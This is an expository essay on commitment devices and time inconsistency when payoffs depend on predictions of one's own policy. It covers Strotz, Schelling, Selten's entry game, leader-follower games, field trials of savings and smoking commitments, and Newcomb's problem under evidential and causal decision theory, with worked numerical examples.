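# Commitment and Time Inconsistency When Payoffs Depend on Predictions of One's Own Policy

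## What it means for a payoff to depend on a prediction of one's own policy

A plan is time-inconsistent when it looks best in advance but is no longer the agent's best choice when the time comes to carry it out. One common cause is a payoff that depends on a prediction of the agent's behavior. Other people, or a machine, treat the agent well or badly today according to what they expect it to do tomorrow, and by tomorrow that treatment cannot be changed. For example, a government that wants factories benefits from promising low taxes on them, but once they are built, it has a reason to break the promise. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1950s as credible commitment. Economists took it up in the 1970s as a choice between rules and discretion, and philosophers know it mainly through thought experiments, most famously Newcomb's problem.

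All of this work uses the terms *ex ante* and *ex post*. A plan is judged *ex ante* before the forecast exists, and *ex post* once the forecast is fixed and the agent can no longer affect it.

### Trees, acts and policies

In the usual theory of choice under risk, an agent should maximise expected utility. This means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results for each option, and taking the option with the highest total. The teaching page *A very fast intro to decision theory* describes a manufacturer choosing between products. One has an 80% chance of earning $5,000 and a 20% chance of losing $1,000, for an expected value of $3,800. Another has a 60% chance of earning $10,000 and a 40% chance of losing $3,000, for an expected value of $4,800. The second product is therefore the better choice under this rule, even though it is twice as likely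 to lose money. Utility replaces dollars when an agent does not value every dollar equally. The made-up figures below are all in units of utility.

A table is enough for a single choice. For several choices in a row, theorists draw a decision tree, which branches wherever the agent chooses or chance settles something and shows the payoffs at its tips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* works through the standard example, Ulysses sailing home past the sirens. He can have his crew tie him to the mast and get home with some humiliation, or he can sail unbound and choose at the island whether to stay for good or sail on with his dignity intact. He would most like to sail unbound and then continue home, but he knows that if he does sail unbound, the song will change his mind and he will stay.

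An act is what the agent does at one point of choice. A policy specifies what it would do at every point of choice it might reach. Ulysses has two points of choice with two options at each, so he has four policies. The two in which he is tied to the mast have the same outcome and differ only in what he would have done unbound. That difference matters once somebody else predicts what he would have done and acts on the prediction.

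There are two ways to solve such a tree. One is to list every policy, work out the value of each, and pick the best, which turns a series of decisions into a single one. Huntley (2011), in *Sequential Decision Making For Choice Functions On Gambles*, calls this "normal form". The other is backward induction. The agent starts at the last choice, works out what it will actually do there, replaces that part of the tree with the result, and moves back a step. Ulysses sees that he will stay once he reaches the island, so sailing unbound means life with the sirens. Being tied to the mast is better, so he calls for the rope. The rope is a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that removes or penalizes a later option. Backward induction needs a last choice to start from, and a problem with no final period does not have one, as Kydland and Prescott (1977) pointed out in *Rules Rather than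 Discretion*.

For a great many trees the two methods agree. The interest of the present subject lies in a simple tree where they do not.

### A benefit, a cost and a forecast

Suppose a firm runs a forecasting program over its staff records every Sunday night. On Monday it pays a bonus worth 100 to each worker the program predicts will turn up for an unpleasant shift on Friday. Working the shift is as bad for the worker as losing 20. Nobody checks attendance or takes back the bonus, and the worker is leaving the firm on Saturday anyway. These last conditions are artificial, but they remove the effects of reputation, law and conscience, any of which would change the payoffs by giving the worker another reason to turn up.

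Call the benefit B, the cost of performing c, and the probability that the forecast is right p. A worker whose policy is to perform gets the benefit with probability p and bears the cost for certain, so the policy is worth pB − c. A worker whose policy is not to perform gets the benefit only when the forecast is wrong, so that policy is worth (1 − p)B. Subtracting one from the other, performing is better ex ante when

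(2p − 1)B > c,

which is the same as p > (1 + c/B)/2. For the bonus the threshold is 0.6.

| Accuracy of the forecast (p) | Policy "perform" | Policy "do not perform" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 55 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 70 | 10 |
| 1 | 80 | 0 |

Now move to Friday morning. Either the money is in the account or it isn't. If it is, going to work leaves the worker with 80 and staying home leaves 100. If it isn't, the figures are −20 and 0. Staying home saves 20 in both cases, and p appears nowhere in the comparison. (Whether a rational agent should reason this way on Friday, or should go on treating its own act as evidence about the bonus, is what divides the parties over Newcomb's problem.)

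The forecast need not be very accurate. David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, published the same threshold in slightly more general form. He let the predictor's accuracy differ depending on what the agent does, and required the average of the two accuracies to exceed (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small sum to the large one. In Newcomb's problem these sums are usually a thousand dollars and a million, so the threshold is .5005. Lewis himself thought it rational to take the thousand however reliable the predictor, so he used the formula to mark where the two camps begin to disagree, not to recommend a choice. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work the same problem with a predictor that is right 75% of the time. Leaving the thousand behind is then worth $750,000 ex ante, and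 taking it is worth $251,000. The difference of $499,000 equals (2p − 1)B − c. Kydland and Prescott had similarly said that their argument about governments requires the public to have only some ability to foresee policy, not perfect foresight.

"Ex ante" here means that the agent settles its policy before whatever the forecast is based on, as Cooper and colleagues say in a footnote. Suppose the firm's program accurately predicts who turns up on Fridays from school reports written ten years ago. Then p may still be 0.9, but a worker who resolves on Saturday to become reliable doesn't change the reports, so the bonus becomes no likelier. The table then describes how well reliable and unreliable workers do on average, but it gives this worker no causal reason to change. So for any real predictor, we need to know what its forecasts are based on as well as how often they are right.

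Where the condition does hold, the ability to bind oneself is valuable. At p = 0.9, a worker who cannot bind herself and knows she will stay home on Friday has an expected payoff of 10. If she could make the Friday shift unavoidable before Sunday night, in a way that showed up in the records, her expected payoff would be 70. She should therefore be willing to give up as much as 60 to remove the option of staying home. This is odd in ordinary decision theory, where an extra option can at worst go unused, but game theorists find it less odd. *The Hangman's Paradox and Newcomb's Paradox as Psychological Games* places Newcomb's problem among the games in which an additional attractive option leaves a player worse off because having it changes what others expect. It models such games with payoffs that depend on beliefs as well as actions.

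A policy can also be random, with the worker turning up with probability q. If F(q) is the probability that the bonus arrives under that policy, the policy is worth F(q)B − qc. When F rises linearly from 1 − p to p, the best q is always 0 or 1 and the earlier threshold still applies. With other shapes, the best q can lie between 0 and 1. Cooper and colleagues, who call F the dependence function, discuss an S-shaped one, F(q) = 1/6 + 2q² − (4/3)q³, for a twin who tends to act like the agent but wavers more. With that function in the bonus case, the best policy is to turn up about 95% of the time, which is worth 63.9, compared with 63.3 for always turning up. The gain is tiny, but it shows that "be predictable and perform" is not always the best policy ex ante.

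### Three sources of time inconsistency

Ulysses abandons his plan because his tastes change. Much of the psychology of self-control concerns such changes, usually caused by the approach of a reward. Suppose someone values a reward at its size divided by one plus the number of days she must wait. Offered 60 in ten days or 100 in twelve, she values the first at about 5.5 and the second at about 7.7, so she plans to wait for the 100. On the tenth day, the 60 is worth 60 to her and the 100 only about 33, so she takes the 60. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the result as two discount curves that cross, and gives the example of a person who always means to start saving for retirement after one more indulgence.

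A planning horizon can have a similar effect without impatience. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) notes that an agent with a sliding horizon, which counts only a fixed number of upcoming steps, is time-inconsistent because each step brings into view a period that its earlier plan ignored. An agent that counts everything up to a fixed date avoids this problem. The paper defines a time-consistent optimal policy as one that picks, after every possible history, the act with the highest value given that the agent will follow the policy from then on.

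The second source is the forecast, and it requires no change of taste. On both Sunday and Friday, the worker ranks the four outcomes in the same order: bonus without shift, bonus with shift, neither, shift without bonus. By Friday only two of them are still open to her, and she does not control which two. Kydland and Prescott built their argument on this point, assuming a single, unchanging social objective that everyone accepts. They also denied that shortsightedness was to blame, since their policymaker weighs the whole future at every step. But the policymaker leaves out the effect of today's choice on decisions people made earlier in expectation of it. When it awarded them the Nobel prize in economics, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2004) also pointed out, in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics*, that the result requires neither a conflict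 between government and citizens nor an unforeseen shock.

Standard theory does not rule this out. Peter Hammond showed in the 1970s and 1980s that an agent who maximises expected utility, and who revises its probabilities in the standard way, can always carry out the path it judged best at the start of a decision tree. The worker fits that description but still stays in bed, because the odds of the bonus depend on what the worker later does about the shift, even though the chance point for the bonus comes earlier in the tree. In an ordinary decision tree, the odds at a chance point do not depend on later choices. Kydland and Prescott described the difference by saying that economic planning is "not a game against nature".

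The third source is information that arrives along the way. Given Hammond's result, learning something is harmless in an ordinary tree. It causes trouble when the payoff in one branch depends on what the agent would do in another, because an agent that learns which branch it is in will normally stop caring about the others. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes this in terms of updating. Ordinary conditioning discards the value of branches that an observation has ruled out, whereas the paper's alternative rule carries that value forward as a fixed sum. Nearly all the cases that philosophers debate here also involve a predictor, so this source is not sharply separate from the second.

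### What is predicted, and by whom

The firm's program forecasts an act, and the reasons for the act do not affect the bonus. In other cases the payoff depends on an intention. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire pays a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink an unpleasant but ultimately harmless toxin the following afternoon. The money arrives before the drinking and does not depend on it. The cost c still matters, even though the agent could collect the money and then not drink, because a person who is confident that she will not drink can hardly intend to.

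In other cases the forecast covers a whole policy, including what it prescribes for situations that never arise. Kydland and Prescott's example is a flood plain where nobody should build. If people build houses there anyway, the government's best choice is to protect the houses with dams and levees. People who foresee this will build. If they expected the government to refuse protection, they would not build, and the government would never face the choice they had predicted.

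This changes the calculation because the agent no longer bears the cost of performing every time. Suppose the agent bears it only when the benefit has failed to arrive, as with a refusal to protect houses that people have built anyway. "Perform" is then worth pB − (1 − p)c. With the bonus figures and p = 0.9, that is 88, compared with 70 in the original case, and the threshold falls from 0.6 to about 0.55. With a promise to pay for something after receiving it, the agent bears the cost only when the benefit has arrived, so the policy is worth p(B − c), or 72. The conflict remains in both versions, because the agent still saves c by not performing when the occasion arises.

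Some predictors are mechanical, and others have aims of their own. Lewis stressed that Newcomb's problem does not require anyone to hold a belief about the agent, because a computer could run a process whose output happens to track the agent's choice and use it to control whether a machine puts the money in the box. For such a predictor, p is a fact about the process, and the agent can take it as given. House-builders on a flood plain, by contrast, lose if they guess wrong, so they try to work out what the government will have reason to do once the houses are there. Economists usually assume that such people have rational expectations, meaning that their forecasts are correct on average given what they know, including what they know of the policymaker's incentives.

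An agent facing predictors of this second kind is in a harder position than one facing a mechanical predictor, which might have predicted performance from the agent's character and paid. Predictors of the second kind can do Friday's subtraction as easily as the agent can, and they conclude that the agent will not perform. Announcing the better policy does not help. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences illustrates this with two periods. A government that cannot bind itself may declare in the first period that it will follow the plan it would have chosen under commitment, but it would do better to renege in the second, and the public knows this from the start. If the forecasts are perfect and the agent is known to choose afresh on the day, it receives nothing, as shown in the bottom right-hand corner of the table.

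Researchers have asked different questions about this common structure. Game theorists asked how a threat or promise can be credible when carrying it out will hurt the person who made it. Those who studied self-control asked how a person can keep to a plan that her later preferences will oppose. Economists asked what a government can achieve if the public foresees its incentives, and whether it would do better to follow a fixed rule than to decide afresh in each period. Philosophers who took up Newcomb's problem asked which act is rational once the prediction has been made, and those who took up the toxin puzzle asked whether a rational agent can even intend an act it will have no reason to perform. A later group asked whether an agent should choose acts at all, or should do whatever the best policy prescribes. The philosopher John Broome connected the economists' problem to the philosophers'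 as early as 1989, in *An economic Newcomb problem*, where he called the theory of rational expectations a perfect example of a practical Newcomb problem.

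## Commitment as a strategic move and as self-control, from 1955

Two economists started the modern theory of commitment while working on unrelated problems. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked why people abandon their own plans. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, asked how a negotiator can make an opponent give way. Both concluded that an agent can gain by giving up options, but only Schelling's reason depends on what someone else expects.

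### A person at odds with her later selves

Strotz imagined a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a stretch of time. At date τ she values a plan at

∫ λ(t − τ) u[C(t), t] dt,

where C(t) is consumption at date t, u is the satisfaction it gives at that date, and λ is a weight that depends on how far away the date is. As time passes, the weights move along with her. Strotz proved that she will go on endorsing her original plan if λ(t) = k^t for some constant k, so that each extra day of delay shrinks the weight by the same proportion, and that no other weights guarantee this. He called this the harmony case. He suspected that most people start life with weights that fall steeply at first and then level off, and that upbringing teaches some of them to behave as if the weights fell evenly.

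Suppose she has 90 to spend over three months, and spending C in a month gives her utility √C. She always gives the current month a weight of 1 and each later month a weight of ½. In January, her best plan is to spend 60, then 15, then 15. But in February, with 30 left, February has the full weight and March still has ½, so she spends 24 and leaves 6. Strotz used the word "spendthrift" for someone who keeps departing from their plans this way without noticing.

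A person who does notice can respond in two ways. Under precommitment, she arranges in January that she cannot overspend in February. Strotz's examples include Christmas savings clubs that pay poor interest, and his own choice to receive a nine-month salary in twelve instalments. Under consistent planning, she gives up the ideal plan and picks the best one she will follow. She knows that in February she will spend four fifths of whatever is left, so saving is worth less to her in January than it would be if she were going to spend the money well. Her best plan is to spend about 62 in January, which leads her to spend about 22 in February and 6 in March. Judged by her January preferences, this barely improves on the spendthrift's path. She would give up 3 of her 90 for a lock that enforced an even split between the later months.

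Her February self doesn't want the lock. It would leave her 15 to spend now and 15 for March, a plan she values at 5.8, while she values the unlocked path at 5.9. Strotz expected this conflict and remarked that a precommitment nobody later regretted would have had no purpose. He was less sure which self an outsider should side with, since he thought of one individual over time as an infinity of individuals. He thought people don't bind themselves more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, which makes it worth giving something up to keep options open.

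### Binding oneself to move somebody else

Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school from reviews of the founding book of game theory, a book he had not read. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing it in practice. According to Philippe Fontaine, the dominant policy question when Schelling wrote up the idea was how the United States could demonstrate its commitment to the "free world".

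His main example is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows the house is worth that much to the buyer, so saying "sixteen and no more" doesn't prove that the buyer would refuse to pay more. But the buyer can make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeit $5,000 if he does. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house, and if he sells, the bet costs the buyer nothing.

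Schelling identified several ways this can fail. The seller might find the third party and pay a modest sum to have the bet cancelled. He might have made his own bet at $19,000, in which case the two men have committed to incompatible prices and cannot make a deal. If he never hears about the buyer's bet, the buyer has given up his freedom to pay more and gained nothing. If they bargain by letter, the advantage may go to whoever is known to be out of reach, since the other's letters cannot deter him from committing himself.

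The same reasoning applies to threats, but some are harder to commit to than others. Sometimes the speaker threatens to do what he would want to do anyway. But if the act would hurt him too, such as calling a costly strike over a few cents, he has no incentive to carry it out, either before the event or after it. He only wants the other side to expect that he will. Schelling wrote that the speaker can create this expectation by staking his reputation, hiring an agent with rigid instructions, or contracting to pay someone if he doesn't carry out the threat. He also noticed that potential victims use the same tactic. A time lock on a bank vault protects the staff because a robber who knows about it has no reason to threaten them.

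### An entry game and the test of credibility

A small game illustrates the problem. A shopkeeper is deciding whether to open in a town where a chain store has no competitors. The payoffs below come from a game the German economist Reinhard Selten published in 1978.

| What happens | Shopkeeper | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| The shopkeeper stays out | 1 | 5 |
| The shopkeeper enters and the chain shares the market | 2 | 2 |
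| The shopkeeper enters and the chain starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

The chain would like to deter entry by threatening a price war. Backward induction starts with the chain's decision after entry. Sharing the market gives the chain 2 and a price war gives it 0, so it shares. The shopkeeper anticipates this and enters to get 2 instead of 1, which leaves the chain with 2.

Suppose the chain can no longer share the market, perhaps because its owner has signed a contract that obliges it to undercut any local competitor. The shopkeeper would then get 0 from entering, so she stays out and the chain earns 5. Losing the option raises the chain's payoff by 3, and it never has to fight the war it committed to. The contract can deter her even if she isn't certain it will hold. If she thinks it will hold with probability q, entering is worth 2(1 − q) to her, and she stays out whenever q is above one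 half.

A penalty can also commit the chain to fighting. Suppose the chain promises to pay an outsider 3 if it ever shares the market. Sharing would then leave it with −1, so it would rather fight. But once a shopkeeper has entered, the chain could offer the outsider 1 to cancel the agreement. The outsider would get 1 instead of nothing, and the chain could share the market and keep 1 instead of the 0 it would get from fighting. A shopkeeper who foresees this deal will enter, so the penalty deters her only if the outsider is hard to reach or known never to renegotiate.

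In the original game, the empty threat is part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody would gain by changing only her own. "Stay out" together with "fight if she enters" qualifies because planning to fight doesn't lower a player's payoff when nobody enters. In 1965, as Econlib recounts, Selten introduced a stricter requirement, subgame perfection. A subgame is the part of the tree starting at a single decision, where the player knows everything that has happened so far, and including everything that can follow. The strategies must form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. "Fight if she enters" fails this requirement in the subgame after entry, but meets it once the option to share is removed.

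Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009) traces this work back to Schelling. John von Neumann had argued that any game can be reduced to a single round in which the players simultaneously choose complete plans. This reduction tends to hide questions of timing. Selten noted in 1964 that the cooperative theory of the day assumed away the problem of how people commit themselves to promises or threats.

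Under subgame perfection, a threat or promise is credible only if carrying it out is the agent's best choice when the time comes, so a commitment device has to change the game tree, and resolve alone is not enough. Philosophers who defend resolute choice, which means carrying out a plan because one adopted it, reject this. Selten himself found it hard to accept what subgame perfection implies when the chain faces twenty shopkeepers in twenty towns, one after another. The chain will share the market in the last town, so fighting in the nineteenth would deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. The chain therefore earns 40 in all, when deterring every shopkeeper would have earned it 100.

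### What a leader gains

Game theorists call the player who commits first the leader and the one who responds the follower. The following example comes from Bagwell (1995), *Commitment and observability in games*. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| Leader expands | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader holds back | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader holds back, because holding back gives it 1 more than expanding, whatever the follower does. The follower resists, and each gets 4. If the leader can first commit to expanding, the follower's best reply is to yield, and the leader gets 5.

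The leader can do better still by committing to a lottery. If she expands with probability x, the follower is willing to yield as long as x is at least ½. The leader then gets 6 − x on average, which is 5.5 at x = ½. The follower is indifferent at ½, but the leader can make sure he yields by expanding 51% of the time, which gives her 5.49. Because she is committing to the odds, the follower must know them and must not see the outcome of the draw before choosing. The leader must also be unable to draw again, since she would prefer to hold back whenever the outcome is to expand.

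Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved a general result about such lotteries. It covers any finite two-player game in which the leader commits to a mixed strategy (a choice of odds over her actions) and the follower always plays a best reply. The leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as her payoffs when both players move at once. They are also at least as high as her payoffs in correlated equilibrium, where the players may act on signals from a go-between. The comparison is between sets because ties in the follower's payoffs can leave the leader with a range of possible payoffs. The leader can always commit to the odds she would have used anyway, so leading gives her the same result or a better one. This isn't guaranteed if she commits to a single action, since a penalty kicker who commits to the left, for example,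 loses to a goalkeeper who knows it.

With three or more players, most of these conclusions fail. Partial commitment can also leave a leader worse off than no commitment. In *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022) let the leader commit only to certain sets of actions, leaving the choice within the set open. If the sets divide her options into adjacent intervals, she does no worse than in the worst outcome of simultaneous choice, but with other collections of sets she can do worse.

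### What the follower must see

This assumes that the follower knows what the leader has done. Bagwell asked what happens if the follower sees the leader's action through a signal that is occasionally wrong. If the leader is certain to expand in equilibrium, the follower treats any signal to the contrary as an error and yields regardless. But then the leader can hold back and collect 6, so certain expansion can't be an equilibrium. The only equilibrium without randomizing is the old one in which each gets 4, so even the slightest noise seems to eliminate the advantage of moving first.

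The result depends on the players not randomizing. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, proved that the kind of game Bagwell analyzed always has another equilibrium, in mixed strategies, with an outcome close to that of full commitment when the noise is small. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed this equilibrium for the example above. When the signal is right 99% of the time, the leader expands with probability 0.99. A follower who sees the signal for holding back still yields about half the time, and the leader's payoff is about 4.99, compared with 5 under perfect observation.

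Turocy found that this equilibrium exists when the signal is right at least three quarters of the time. A signal that is wrong at least that often works equally well, since the follower can read it backwards. The threshold comes from the same formula as in the Friday bonus example. The leader gains B = 2 if the follower yields, and expanding costs her c = 1, so the threshold is (1 + c/B)/2 = 0.75.

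At 99% accuracy the game still has three equilibria, and in the other two the leader rarely or never expands. Which one people reach is partly an empirical matter. *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, a laboratory experiment, tested four versions of a similar game with signals of different quality, and experienced players did not behave as Bagwell predicted. *The Fragility of Commitment* describes a different obstacle, in which the follower can observe the leader perfectly but has to pay a little to look. A follower who is sure what she will see won't pay, and a leader who isn't observed has no reason to expand. In many standard games, even a small cost therefore leads to the same payoffs as if the follower could not observe the leader at all. Commitment regains its value in that model if the players are not fully rational and sometimes make mistakes, which may be why practical negotiators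 worry about this problem less than theorists do.

### Two uses for a rope

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster gave the self-control side its best-known treatment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In *Rational Self-Commitment*, Verbeek (2007) sets out Elster's definition, under which an agent binds herself if she acts now to remove some of the options she would otherwise have later, and if binding herself is easier and less burdensome than doing the right thing later without help. Being tied to the mast meets this definition, but Schelling's bet strictly does not, because the buyer can still pay $17,000 and take the loss.

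In Verbeek's version of the story, Ulysses is walking home to dinner past a bar called the Sirens. He knows he will want to go in once his friends call him, so on Elster's view he should take another street. Elster doubted that people can choose against what they most prefer at the time, so he thought merely deciding to go home would be useless. But it is not obvious that the earlier preference should win. Verbeek's example is an eleven-year-old boy who finds girls repellent but expects to change his mind, as older boys have. The boy would be foolish to bind himself to a life without girls, because he has no reason to distrust his later judgment.

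With a predictor this question doesn't come up, because the worker who wants the bonus has the same preferences on Sunday and on Friday.

The two uses differ in whether the device still works when nobody else knows about it. The sirens sing whether or not Ulysses is tied up, so his rope can be invisible as long as it holds. A device aimed at a predictor has to show up in whatever the forecast is based on. It doesn't strictly have to hold, since a worthless contract that everyone believes in will keep the shopkeeper out. Some devices serve both purposes. When Elster's smoker tells her friends that she is quitting, she makes a relapse more embarrassing and also changes what they expect of her.

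### Field trials of personal devices

Economists have offered real customers ways to guard against their own changing tastes. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a bank in the Philippines and offered a special savings account to 710 of them, chosen at random. The client picked a date or a target sum, and the account blocked withdrawals until it was reached. The account paid no more interest than an ordinary one, so its only attraction was the restriction. Twenty-eight percent of those who received the offer opened an account. After a year, savings in the whole group that received the offer, including the people who turned it down, had risen by about 80% relative to the control group.

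Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, invited smokers in the Philippines to deposit money for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed; otherwise it went to charity. Only 11% signed up. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass the test at six months, and a difference remained in surprise tests after a year. The effect is small across everyone invited, but sizeable if it came entirely from the 11% who signed up.

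Later work is less encouraging. In another Philippine savings experiment, reported in Anett John's *When Commitment Fails* (2020), 55% of the people who chose a contract with penalties defaulted and lost money. John argues that many of them knew they had a problem with self-control but underestimated it, and so picked contracts they could not keep. *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices* (2025) reports a similar pattern among people in Malawi who staked deposits on getting an HIV test. Signing up also does not prove that a person foresees her own weakness. In the gym experiment of *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), about half of those who took a contract to attend more often also took one to attend less often. A review chapter by Shefrin (2025) surveys the economic models of such changes of mind but does not pool the trials.

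None of these experiments involved paying people in advance according to a prediction of what they would do. The bank released the savings when the client reached her goal, and the smoker's deposit depended on the test. The trials show that some people will pay to restrain their later selves, but not whether they would do so to improve somebody else's forecast of their behavior, or whether they would follow through once they already had the reward. Testing this would require paying people according to a forecast of what they will do, and randomly varying whether the forecaster can see that they have bound themselves. The laboratory tests of Bagwell's game come closest, but in those the second player responds to a move that the first has already made.

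## Newcomb's problem and causal decision theory, 1969 to 1981

Philosophers came to the subject through a puzzle in which people are paid according to a forecast of what they will do. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised it in 1960 and never published it. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) recounts that the philosopher Robert Nozick heard it in 1963 through a mutual friend at a cocktail party, which he later called "the most consequential party I have attended". Nozick put the puzzle in his dissertation and published a paper on it in 1969.

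An agent faces two boxes and may take both or only the second. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1 million or nothing. A being with an excellent record of predicting such choices has already predicted this one. It put the million in the second box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that the agent would take both or choose at random. The agent knows all this. Nozick gave no figure for the being's accuracy, and said only that the agent is almost certain the prediction is right. Philosophers call the two choices one-boxing and two-boxing.

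| | Million in the second box | Second box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the second box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick restated the two opposing arguments in Martin Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). On the expected-value argument, the agent should take only the second box, because a person who does so will almost certainly leave with $1 million, while a person who takes both will almost certainly find the second box empty and leave with $1,000. On the dominance argument, the agent should take both. One option dominates another if it does better in every possible state of the world, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whether or not the million is in the second box.

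Dominance reasoning is not always reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who argues that he shouldn't study because the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it. He ignores that studying makes him more likely to pass. Dominance also depends on how the agent divides the possibilities. If the columns of the table were "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", one-boxing would pay more in the first and two-boxing in the second, so neither would dominate.

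Nozick first considered a rule that would avoid such mistakes. An agent may rely on dominance only if the states are just as probable whichever act it chooses, and must otherwise calculate expected value. This rule favors one box, but Nozick rejected it because of another case. Suppose a man knows that his father was either S or T. S died young of a painful inherited disease, and the gene for it also gives people a leaning towards scholarship. The man must choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and would be somewhat happier in graduate school whether or not he has the gene. But choosing graduate school would be evidence that S was his father, so under the rule he should choose baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the man's choice of career can't change who his father was.

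He concluded that the important question is whether the act influences the state. He also saw a weakness in his example, since the man's preference for scholarship is already evidence about his father and his choice may add no further evidence. And he warned that nobody can settle a hard case just by pointing to a similar easy one, because whatever makes one case harder might also change the answer. He applied the same warning to readers on the other side, one of whom had written that Newcomb's problem is equivalent to a game in which the human moves first and openly.

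### Two formulas for the value of an act

Evidential decision theory (EDT), which Richard Jeffrey set out in 1965, tells an agent to choose the act A with the highest value of

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) u(A, S).

Each S is a possible state of the world, P(S | A) is the probability of that state given that the agent does A, and u(A, S) is the utility of doing A in that state. Causal decision theory (CDT) replaces this with

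U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A, K),

where each K is a full account of the facts that the act cannot influence, and P(K) is its unconditional probability. If chance still has a part to play once K is settled, u(A, K) is itself an average over the ways things could turn out.

CDT began with a letter that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker wrote in May 1972, just after reading Nozick's paper, and later published as *Letter to David Lewis* (1980). He proposed weighting each outcome by the probability that it would come about if the agent were to act. An act can be evidence for a desirable state without helping to produce it, and Stalnaker wrote that "only an ostrich" would treat such evidence as a reason to act. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978. They described V as measuring an act's news value, or how welcome it would be to learn that one had done it, and U as measuring how well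 the act serves the agent's goals.

Stalnaker's version relies on probabilities that may not exist. For example, before anyone tosses a coin, there may be no fact about whether it would land heads if tossed. Brian Skyrms in 1980 and David Lewis in 1981 avoided this problem by including the causal facts in the states, which gives the formula for U above. All these versions favor taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

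The difference between the theories is easiest to see where a correlation is partly causal. Stalnaker imagined a man who thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer or that a single genetic makeup inclines people to both. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of smokers and 5% of nonsmokers get cancer. Under EDT, the man counts the full 15 percentage points against smoking if he has no other evidence about his genes. Under CDT, he counts only 7.5, because he thinks there is an even chance that smoking would not raise his risk.

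### The problem at 99% accuracy

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. EDT then gives

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000,

so one box is better by $979,000.

For CDT, the contents of the second box are a fact the act cannot influence. Let m be the agent's probability that the million is there. Then

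U(one box) = 1,000,000m

U(both boxes) = 1,000,000m + 1,000,

so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever m is. An agent with no idea what she will do might set m at one half, which makes the two options worth $500,000 and $501,000. If she is sure she will take both, m is only 0.01 and they are worth $10,000 and $11,000. An agent who follows CDT therefore doesn't expect to get rich. Stalnaker pointed out that once she has made what he considered the rational choice, she should bet that the million isn't there. Had she taken one box she should have bet the other way, but he saw no reason in this for regret, because choosing differently would have changed only the fair odds.

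The argument for one box requires much less than 99% accuracy. EDT favors one box under the same condition that made performing the better policy in the Friday bonus case, so by Lewis's formula the predictor's accuracy only has to exceed 0.5005. Many of Gardner's readers worked out the same figure, which assumes that every dollar is worth the same. For someone who values the million only ten times as much as the thousand, the threshold is 0.55. The political scientist William Riker suggested that one-boxers and two-boxers differ in how they value money. Nozick replied that two people could make the same choices among ordinary gambles and still disagree about Newcomb's problem.

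### Asking the question before the prediction

Suppose the agent hears about the game a day before the being makes its prediction, and can bind herself to take only one box in a way the being will take into account. Binding herself influences the prediction, so CDT has to count that effect. She can expect $990,000 if she binds herself. Otherwise, she knows she will take both boxes when the time comes, and she can expect only $11,000. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 to bind herself.

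Once the being has made its prediction, the same agent would pay up to $1,000 to get rid of it.

| How much better one box is than two | Before the prediction | After the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | $979,000 | −$1,000 |
| EDT | $979,000 | $979,000 |

As with the Friday bonus, this time inconsistency comes from the forecast, not from a change of taste. The agent can influence the prediction only before it is made, and CDT treats things she can influence differently from things she can't. An agent who follows EDT doesn't reverse her preference here, because her probability that the million is there, given that she takes one box, is 0.99 both before and after the prediction. She will take one box anyway, so she has no reason to pay for a commitment device.

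Instead of using a physical lock, a CDT agent could sign a contract before the prediction, promising to pay a friend $1,500 if she ever takes both boxes. Like the chain store's penalty, the contract works only if the predictor expects the friend not to renegotiate.

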